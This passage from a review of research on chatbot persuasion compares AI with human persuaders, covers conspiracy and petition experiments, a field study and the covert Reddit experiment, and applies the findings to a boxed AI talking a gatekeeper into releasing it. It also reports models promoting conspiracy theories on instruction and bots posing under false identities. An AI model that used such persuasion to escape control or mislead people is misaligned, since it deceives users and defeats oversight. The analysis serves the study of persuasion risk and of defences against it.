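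Lin and colleagues did not test human persuaders, and they took their figures for adverts from earlier research. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and compared some of the models with a real advocacy video in the same experiment. The question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A video of 30 to 60 seconds increased the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with chatbots increased it by 20.3 points on average.

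A technical fault replaced the minimum wage video with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from their own earlier study instead. Chatbots were more persuasive on this issue too, by 13.6 points to 5.9. The earlier study had found no clear difference between adverts and an older Claude model, so improvements in the models probably explain part of the change.

A second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models with each other:

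| Model | Increase in the share agreeing with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 points |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 points |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 points |

The averages are uncertain, but Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. These figures count people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so they aren't comparable with the shifts on a 0 to 100 scale in the other experiments.

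The comparison with adverts also doesn't show how a chatbot would do against a good human persuader with the same amount of time. The typical chatbot in the first experiment wrote more than 600 words and answered objections, which no short video can do. A campaign choosing how to spend its budget might still want to know whether chatbots or adverts work better.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes with a persuader. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic,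 OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in a 2025 study by the same lead author.

To find good human opponents, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to research those issues in advance. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

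| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Selecting the best laypeople helped the human side, since they did about as well as the canvassers. But the AI was still more persuasive than every human group, and it led on all ten issues.

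A few people could be much more persuasive than their group's average, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations on average, and the method pulls such uncertain estimates towards the group's average, so it could understate an exceptional persuader's effect. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16, so there is no good evidence that anybody in these groups could match the AI.

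### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them. To see if persuaders could do the same, Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI and read its instructions. They could also review their old conversations, see how much each one had persuaded the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

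The coached debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. (The lead before coaching was 6.0 points when calculated against the AI conversations in the same experiment, instead of the 4.6 from all three experiments together.)

Making the AI write shorter messages more slowly worked much better. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7.

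This may also help explain the early results. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and without personal information it was about as persuasive as humans.

The most likely explanation is the amount of information each persuader gave. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was no longer clear. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number did, and participants hardly noticed when a persuader's claims were false.

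These are still correlations, because the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, and the speed limit changed the length and timing of messages as well. Chen and colleagues also found that telling models to use more information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive.

### Money

People often express an opinion in a survey without acting on it. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. The canvassers already knew the charity, because their firm had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023.

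Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The ratio is

21.3 / 6.6 ≈ 3.2,

which is what it means to say that the AI raised over three times as much. The total donations differed by less, because people in the control group gave something too. Claude got more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more each.

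The sums are tiny compared with the average of about £36 per donor that the firm had raised in its earlier work for the charity (£824,297 from 22,583 donors). Giving away part of a bonus just received from a researcher is much easier than giving £36 of one's own money, and it isn't clear that the AI would keep its lead when asking for the larger amount.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points.

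Most of the persuasion had worn off, though the AI kept a slightly larger share of its effect (14% against 5%). The remaining effect is evidence that participants hadn't merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and it tested only the effect of past conversations. Someone who discusses politics with a chatbot every week might keep renewing the effect, or might tire of it, as the quiz takers seem to have done.

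### How far do these results reach?

AI did better than elite debaters and professional canvassers on the measures in these experiments. Calling this superhuman persuasion is accurate if one names those groups and adds that the test was a short typed conversation with a stranger. The results don't establish that AI beats the best human persuaders, because experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians took no part, and debaters usually try to impress judges rather than change the mind of the person they're arguing with.

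The format probably also favoured the AI. The researchers blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply, so they couldn't use prepared answers. In a spoken conversation, the AI couldn't deliver 300 words instantly. A canvasser on a doorstep can also see how the listener reacts. It is unclear how much this would help, since other research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found only small benefits from using video instead of text in political messages.

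Relationships may matter more. None of the persuaders knew the person they were talking to, whereas a friend or family doctor starts with trust that a stranger has to earn. The participants had signed up for paid research, but most people would probably close a chat window if a stranger started arguing about policy. People may also have stronger feelings about their job or marriage than about most government policies.

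### What would a five-point lead mean for a gatekeeper?

A lead of about 5 points is hard to notice in one person. Somebody who would have ended at 55 after talking to a debater ends at 60 after talking to an AI. People also vary a lot in how they respond. Suppose, for illustration, that individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. If one person talks to the AI and another to the debater, the person who talked to the AI will move further about 57% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected if the two were equally persuasive.

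The same lead can matter a great deal across a population. If a million people's support for a policy were spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 50,000 would be within 5 points below the middle. Moving everyone up 5 points would shift those people from opposing the policy to supporting it, which is enough to decide many elections.

Releasing a boxed AI depends on one person taking one action. A hypothetical gatekeeper might start at 5 out of 100 in willingness to open the box, and act only at 90. An average shift of 13 points would bring this gatekeeper only to 18. Under the assumed bell curve, the AI would achieve the necessary 85-point shift in about 1 of 6,400 conversations, while a debater with an average effect of 8.3 points would achieve it in about 1 of 16,000. These aren't predictions, since real changes of opinion may not follow a bell curve, but they show how a modest average lead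 could become a larger relative advantage in rare, extreme cases. The experiments weren't designed to measure such cases.

Other differences could make the gatekeeper harder or easier to persuade. The gatekeeper knows that the persuader is an AI, has resolved to refuse, and may believe that people will die if the AI is let out. Participants in a paid study had no comparable reason to resist. But the AI's lead over humans was larger among participants who disagreed at the start, at 8.7 points for those fairly opposed to the policy compared with 3.7 for those fairly supportive. The gatekeeper may also spend far longer than 14 minutes with the AI.

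The speed limit result is the most directly useful one for designers of a box, because they decide how much text the AI can send. Restricting today's models to about 50 words every minute and a half removed their advantage over the best humans in the study. But those humans still moved people by almost 10 points, so the gatekeeper would still face something like a well-prepared champion debater. A superintelligence might also choose its 50 words far better than current models do.

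## Why do conversations with chatbots change minds, and do they change actions?

The AI's lead over expert humans disappeared when researchers made it write more slowly and use fewer words, which suggests that it persuades largely through quantity. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already tested this idea against several others. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, and most of them then talked with one of 19 models that argued for it. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the listener to compare their effects directly.

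### What made the models more persuasive

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 6.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted from the trend) | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o's post-training of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
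| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, companies' own chatbots | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Information about the listener | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |

A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. In the comparison with expert persuaders, only 14% remained after five to ten months, so these effects probably fade gradually.

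Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training mattered more. The researchers estimated that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points, less than GPT-4o gained between two versions of the same size. The newer version was the 27 March 2025 update, which Adele Lopez suspects of setting off the Spiral Personas. The two findings may be unrelated, but they show that an ordinary update can change a chatbot's influence on people without the developer announcing it.

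The researchers also trained models to persuade. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, which people can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Groups with little money can therefore use chatbots this persuasive.

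Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect. Such examples had helped the small model that Dalmiere and colleagues trained, perhaps because its training had begun with conspiracy websites and it had more room to improve.

### Many claims, fewer of them true

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions and found that telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to the listener's own moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views, both have a good reputation among campaigners, but they did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

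Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The instruction to use facts took the newer GPT-4o from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. If the relationship holds over that range, the extra claims would be worth at least

15 × 0.3 = 4.5 points.

As in the comparison with expert persuaders, this is a correlation, and something that accompanies making many claims, such as an air of expertise, could explain part of the effect. But the election experiments by Lin and colleagues also suggest that the claims themselves matter. Scientific American reports that their bots persuaded people less when they didn't back up their arguments with evidence.

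Most of what the models claimed was accurate, but the share fell as they became more persuasive. With the instruction to use facts, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers then looked at the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The number of false claims a listener meets in one conversation therefore rises from

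5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 to 22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 6.8.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Does truth have an advantage?

If chatbots persuade people with facts, the side with more true facts should have an advantage, and one well-known experiment seemed to support this. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first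 study and by 12.3 points more in the second. The effect in the first study was just as large two months later.

A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of these conversations as true. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, and their belief in it didn't fall.

In that experiment, however, the AI was nearly always arguing for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue both for and against conspiracy theories. Each of 3,996 Americans chose a theory they were unsure about, and about nine in ten of these theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 0 to 100 scale.

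| Model | When told to argue for the theory | When told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, arguments for the truth were not consistently more persuasive than arguments against it. Participants even rated the safeguard-free GPT-4o's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory. People can't check a dozen claims mid-conversation, so false claims can be as persuasive as true ones.

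The accuracy instruction cut the false side's effect by almost two thirds and left the other side's effect about the same. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A boxed AI could mislead a guard in the same way, even if the guard checked every sentence.

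When researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to support the theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. A company can therefore build a chatbot that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three companies' models did as they were told.

Arguing against a false theory worked better than arguing for it on some other measures. In the first of the four experiments, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory shifted their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief dropped below its starting point. People were also more careful in public than in private. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share willing to post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by less than 9 points with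 every model.

A correction helps only if it arrives in time, and a gatekeeper who isn't allowed to consult anyone is unlikely to get one. On the other hand, Costello and colleagues deliberately chose theories that people were unsure about, and a gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse isn't unsure in that way.

### Do people argue back?

Listeners can also resist persuasion by thinking of objections, but they may do this less with a machine. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more. Many thought that an AI has no real opinions, or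 only fixed ones, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind.

This may not hold for subjects that people care about. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026) ran a similar test with COVID-19 conspiracy theories and found the opposite. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 13.8 points among people who thought they were talking to a human and by 7.9 points among those who knew it was an AI. The second group considered their partner less neutral and did not clearly argue back less. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025) had earlier found about the same effect whether people were told they were talking to a human or an AI. The COVID-19 experiment seems closer to the gatekeeper's position, since a gatekeeper has strong reasons to care about the subject and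 to doubt the AI's neutrality.

Chatbots can also respond to pushback with more persuasion. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to choose a clothing brand for investment. When the consultants questioned its suggestions, GPT-4 tended to defend those suggestions with further arguments.

Most experiments measure opinions only before and after a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked for a rating after each of the AI's messages, then sorted 84 people by how their ratings changed. About half hardly moved, while the rest moved a long way early on and then partly drifted back. The sample is small, and this kind of sorting produces groups even where the differences are gradual. But if the pattern is real, a final rating understates how far some people had moved mid-conversation.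 Such a temporary shift could be decisive for a gatekeeper, who can't undo opening the box by changing their mind later.

### From opinions to actions

To open the box, a person has to act and not just change their mind. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, used real British petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the suffering of mother pigs. To sign one, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

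Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. They raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. The control groups talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as recycling.

The conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures compare strategies, not individuals. With only eight strategies, the correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

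The results for particular strategies are more informative. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures:

| Strategy | Increase in the share who signed |
|---|---|
| A free mix of all the strategies | 23.7 points |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
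| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

Practical help may matter more for changing actions than for changing opinions. In University of British Columbia research on choices such as going vegan, GPT-4 recommended specific vegan brands. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) lists this kind of help as one of the main reasons GPT-4 was persuasive.

But even the weakest strategy in the petition study worked well. Perhaps much of the effect came from spending seven minutes thinking about the petition, which people in the control group never did. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether a person would have collected as many signatures in the same time.

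The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, but they increased signing mainly among those who already did. This suggests a different weak point from the one the old argument emphasized. A guard who already thinks the AI deserves its freedom needs only a push to act on that opinion, not a brilliant argument. Blake Lemoine and the author who fell in love with Charlotte both came to sympathize with a chatbot before they did or planned anything for it. A project could screen its guards for such sympathy, but it would have to repeat the check, since both of them developed it through conversation.

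The strategy of small commitments recalls the AI-box gatekeeper who never opened the box but made one concession after another.

But signing a petition takes only a minute, breaks no promise and puts nobody in danger. These experiments show that a chatbot can get people to do small things they were already inclined to do. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on an action participants had resolved to refuse.

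### A secret argument for one mind?

In the old AI-box argument, the AI works out what its guard is like and then finds the words that will persuade that particular person. The chatbots in these experiments instead gave almost everybody a large amount of relevant material, and those that knew more about the listener were hardly any more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three kinds of personalization. The simplest gave the model the listener's first rating and their written reasons for it. The other two also used details such as age, education and party, either in training the model or in choosing its replies. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. Since Salvi and colleagues withdrew their claim about GPT-4, there is little evidence that a profile makes a chatbot much more persuasive about politics. Personalization does seem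 to help in some other settings. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies in which printed health advice changed people's habits more when it was personalized.

Personalization helps only if different people need different arguments. Some people are certainly easier to persuade than others, but that isn't enough. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues estimated how much final belief differed between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it. The gap was 39.1 points for the most easily moved quarter of participants and 17.5 for the least easily moved. People who trusted AI moved more, and frequent users of AI moved less. If the same argument works best on both quarters, an AI can use a profile to decide whom to approach but not what to say. That could still be useful to a boxed AI with several guards.

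The results are evidence against the idea that a short profile lets today's chatbots find a much better argument for the average person, but they don't rule out several other possibilities.

Even the models without a profile responded to what the listener wrote. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing about the listener in advance, not of adapting during the conversation. The 2024 conspiracy experiment can't show how much adapting helps either, because its chatbot always had the believer's own reasons.

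An average can also hide rare cases. Suppose that a perfectly fitted argument moved one person in 200 by 86 points and did nothing for the other 199. The average gain would be

86 / 200 = 0.43 points,

exactly what the researchers found. There is no sign that this happened, but one person in 200 would be enough for the weak claim about the box.

A chatbot that has talked with someone for a year may have far more information about them than these profiles contained. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, began to test the effect of this with 992 people who asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some models had access to the earlier conversations, some had the results of a long survey about the person, and others had neither. How close people felt to the model and how useful they found it changed mostly because they kept coming back, and less because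 the model had information about them. But personalization did affect what they were willing to share and how they felt about seeking advice. Five days is short, and the models weren't set up to persuade anyone of a particular view.

The experiments show what models from 2024 and 2025 could do with a profile of the person they were persuading. A superintelligence might get much more out of the same few facts, and tests of weaker systems can't rule that out. But hiding the guard's name and history from a boxed AI would probably give little protection, since current chatbots already persuade strangers they know almost nothing about.

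## How much do chatbots persuade people outside experiments?

People in persuasion experiments have agreed to a conversation, and researchers usually pay them to finish it. People rarely use chatbots that way in daily life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) came much closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly pushed against their opinions.

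### The eight-week field experiment

The topic was an economic policy that each participant already had a view on. Kalla randomly assigned people to three groups and compared two of them with the third, which used only an ordinary chatbot.

| Group | What happened | Shift in attitudes | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet persuasion | For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the participant's view whenever the policy came up naturally | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 point |
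| Open persuasion | Eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 points |
| Comparison | An ordinary chatbot only | – | – |

If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person after the open conversation was further towards the chatbot's side than about 64% of the comparison group. For quiet persuasion the figure is 51%, compared with 50% for no effect. Quiet persuasion may have had no effect. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.04 standard deviations between two of them, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's first answers.

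The participants weren't unusually hard to persuade. An open conversation shifted them by 21 points, close to the 20.3 points that Chen, Kalla and Le had found when chatbots argued about college fees. The difference was that nobody in the quiet group had to sit through an argument. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

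The small effect has two possible explanations, and they point to different risks. Perhaps the policy rarely came up. Since

0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 0.09,

the average would look the same if about one participant in eleven had discussed the policy and moved as far as people did in the open conversation, while the others never mentioned it. Or perhaps most people did discuss it, but a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't press its case hard enough to matter. The first explanation would be less reassuring, because people bring up their health or their marriage with a chatbot far more readily than tax policy.

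### Is attention the bottleneck?

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most research on AI persuasion guarantees the first step by requiring participants to see the message, which *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) calls enforced exposure.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, included both steps when they compared the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports their estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI and $100 for traditional methods. That saving is modest for a technology that writes arguments almost for free. Most of the remaining cost presumably comes from getting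 people to listen.

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks that getting someone's attention is difficult. Tadepalli makes the same argument and adds that people in experiments are easy to persuade for other reasons. They probably don't hold their views very strongly if they are willing to take part, and they tend to trust the AI by default. Outside experiments, persuaders such as doorstep canvassers first have to get people to listen.

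The arithmetic is simple. The average shift in a population is the share of people who listen multiplied by the effect on those who do. Suppose that 2% of a population would sit through an open conversation worth 21 points. (The 2% is invented.) The average shift is then

0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points.

The same arithmetic makes quiet persuasion look less harmless, because it reaches everyone who uses the chatbot. If the 49% of American adults who use chatbots all had one that argued quietly for the same policy, and the effect of 1 point is real, the average shift would be

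0.49 × 1 = 0.49 points,

slightly more than from the open conversations. Both figures are too high for a population in which many people already agree with the policy. But they show that a company with a popular chatbot has much less of an attention problem than a campaign does, because its users come back every day for their own reasons.

People disagree about how good AI is at persuasion partly because they disagree about whether getting attention is part of the skill. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, counts it, along with building relationships and reshaping what people want. By this broad definition, Linch places current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional persuader, giving more weight to AI's apparent lack of influence in the world than to the experiments. Someone who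 counts only what happens once a conversation has started can call the same systems better than champion debaters without contradicting Linch.

In the AI-box scenario, the AI does not have to win the gatekeeper's attention, because the gatekeeper's job is to read its messages. Laboratory experiments are closer to the box in this respect than everyday life is, so weak results outside the laboratory offer little reassurance to someone who plans to rely on a human gatekeeper.

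### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Ahead of the American midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used chatbots to text voters who hadn't signed up for an experiment. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, ran one of these campaigns, even though he described himself to CBS News as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people didn't want. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, such chatbots work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

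Few voters wanted to talk. Tadepalli cites one campaign that reported replies from only 1.7% of the people it targeted, of whom 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. Even if everyone who replied had moved as much as the people in Kalla's open conversation, the campaign would have gained

1,700 × 0.21 = 357 supporters.

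That estimate is probably high, since Americans in earlier experiments changed their views much less on presidential candidates than on policies. An effect of that size would change the result only in a very close race.

Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because seeing an AI-generated advert is different from talking to a chatbot, and the many other influences on an election could easily hide a half-point swing from AI.

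Foreign influence operations have had little visible success either. In OpenAI's first report on groups that used ChatGPT for covert propaganda, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely a campaign spreads. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI could report only the operations it caught, and it may have missed a more skilful one. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can make such campaigns larger and better, but leaves open whether they change public opinion.

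Chatbots may have mattered more when voters approached them. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey. Some campaigns responded by trying to influence what chatbots tell voters about their candidates. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that encourages left-leaning people to seek office, told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026) that candidates have "more control than they realize", though this impression is not based on any measurement.

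*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a research centre at Princeton University, describes a more careful test. In the last four days before the vote, 160 people in five states with close Senate races asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same political questions, twice with its memory of them on and twice with it off. Two AI models, which were not told whether memory was on, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans).

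With memory on, ChatGPT's answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized, which makes it hard for a user to notice. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Before the election, McQue had reported chatbots recommending candidates, so this may depend on the chatbot or the wording of the question.

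These results are preliminary, and they measure ChatGPT's answers, not the voters' opinions. But a slant towards the user's side is close to the opposite of what Kalla tested. It would rarely change how anyone votes, though it might make people surer of the vote they had already planned.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Getting attention is much easier on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. In April 2025, *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reported that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there from anonymous accounts earlier that year and counted how often the original posters changed their minds.

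According to Linch, the accounts, which used GPT-4o, did better than about 98% of real users. OpenAI had placed the same model at about the 78th percentile in its own test, in which contractors rated the quality of arguments written for similar posts. The two figures measure different things, and the Reddit accounts also lied about who they were, which gave them an advantage over honest users. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The result therefore doesn't show how persuasive the model's arguments would have been without the false identities.

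After a backlash, the researchers stopped the experiment and dropped their study. Reddit then authorized the forum's moderators to release the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses the identities and claims to authority in those comments.

The argument for secrecy is that a warning would have changed the behaviour under study, since people write differently, and perhaps resist more, when they know that a machine is trying to persuade them. But the forum's users had invited arguments from other people and never agreed to be research subjects. Some may have answered an invented account of rape with sympathy or with memories of their own, and a few such accounts can make users doubt genuine ones. In Kalla's experiment, the chatbot concealed its aim from people who were taking part in a study, which suggests that researchers can study hidden persuasion without using people who never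 agreed to be subjects.

Linch calls the Reddit study unethical but finds it more realistic than most others, because anyone who uses AI to persuade people for harmful ends will probably lie too. The point about lying is fair, but the setting was less realistic, because most people never ask strangers to change their minds.

### What the field experiment could miss

Kalla tested one policy, with one chatbot, for eight weeks. A different chatbot might be more persuasive, especially one that sometimes starts conversations itself, as OpenAI's dots do. A chatbot that kept bringing up trade policy could annoy its users, but a more capable one might raise it when it fits the conversation.

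Whether eight weeks is too short depends on how quickly the effect fades. If nothing faded, a year of quiet persuasion at the same rate would add up to

0.034 × 52 / 8 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations,

more than half the effect of the open conversation. But in the experiments with GPT-4o, only about 40% of an effect remained after a month. If each month adds the same amount and 40% of the previous total survives, the effect levels off at about 0.04 standard deviations, however long the person keeps using the chatbot. Neither assumption has been tested over a year, but the second has some evidence behind it.

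Rare harms would probably escape an experiment of this size as well. Suppose that a chatbot drew one user in 10,000 into a dangerous delusion. The chance of seeing even one case in a group of 1,050 would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁵⁰ ≈ 10%,

yet the same rate would mean 120,000 cases among ChatGPT's weekly users. Kalla's result counts against mass political persuasion by stealth, and it would look the same whether or not such cases existed.

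### Influence without instructions to persuade

Unlike Kalla's chatbot, chatbots in most conversations haven't been told what to argue for, but their answers can still affect what people think or do.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, counted persuasive techniques in simulated conversations that began with questions from Reddit and had a language model playing the user. They found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot replies, compared with 63.4% of popular human comments on the same posts. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique, found in 68.9% of the replies, was the "logical appeal", and a good answer to almost any question gives reasons. The study also didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

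In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies offered encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell sharply to 3.7%. Everyday chatbots therefore seem to leave users more room to think than the chatbots in persuasion experiments do.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found that people changed their views after talking with models that weren't told to persuade them. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans about policy proposals before and after a conversation of about ten minutes. Around 44% of those who discussed the proposals said that talking to the chatbot had changed their views.

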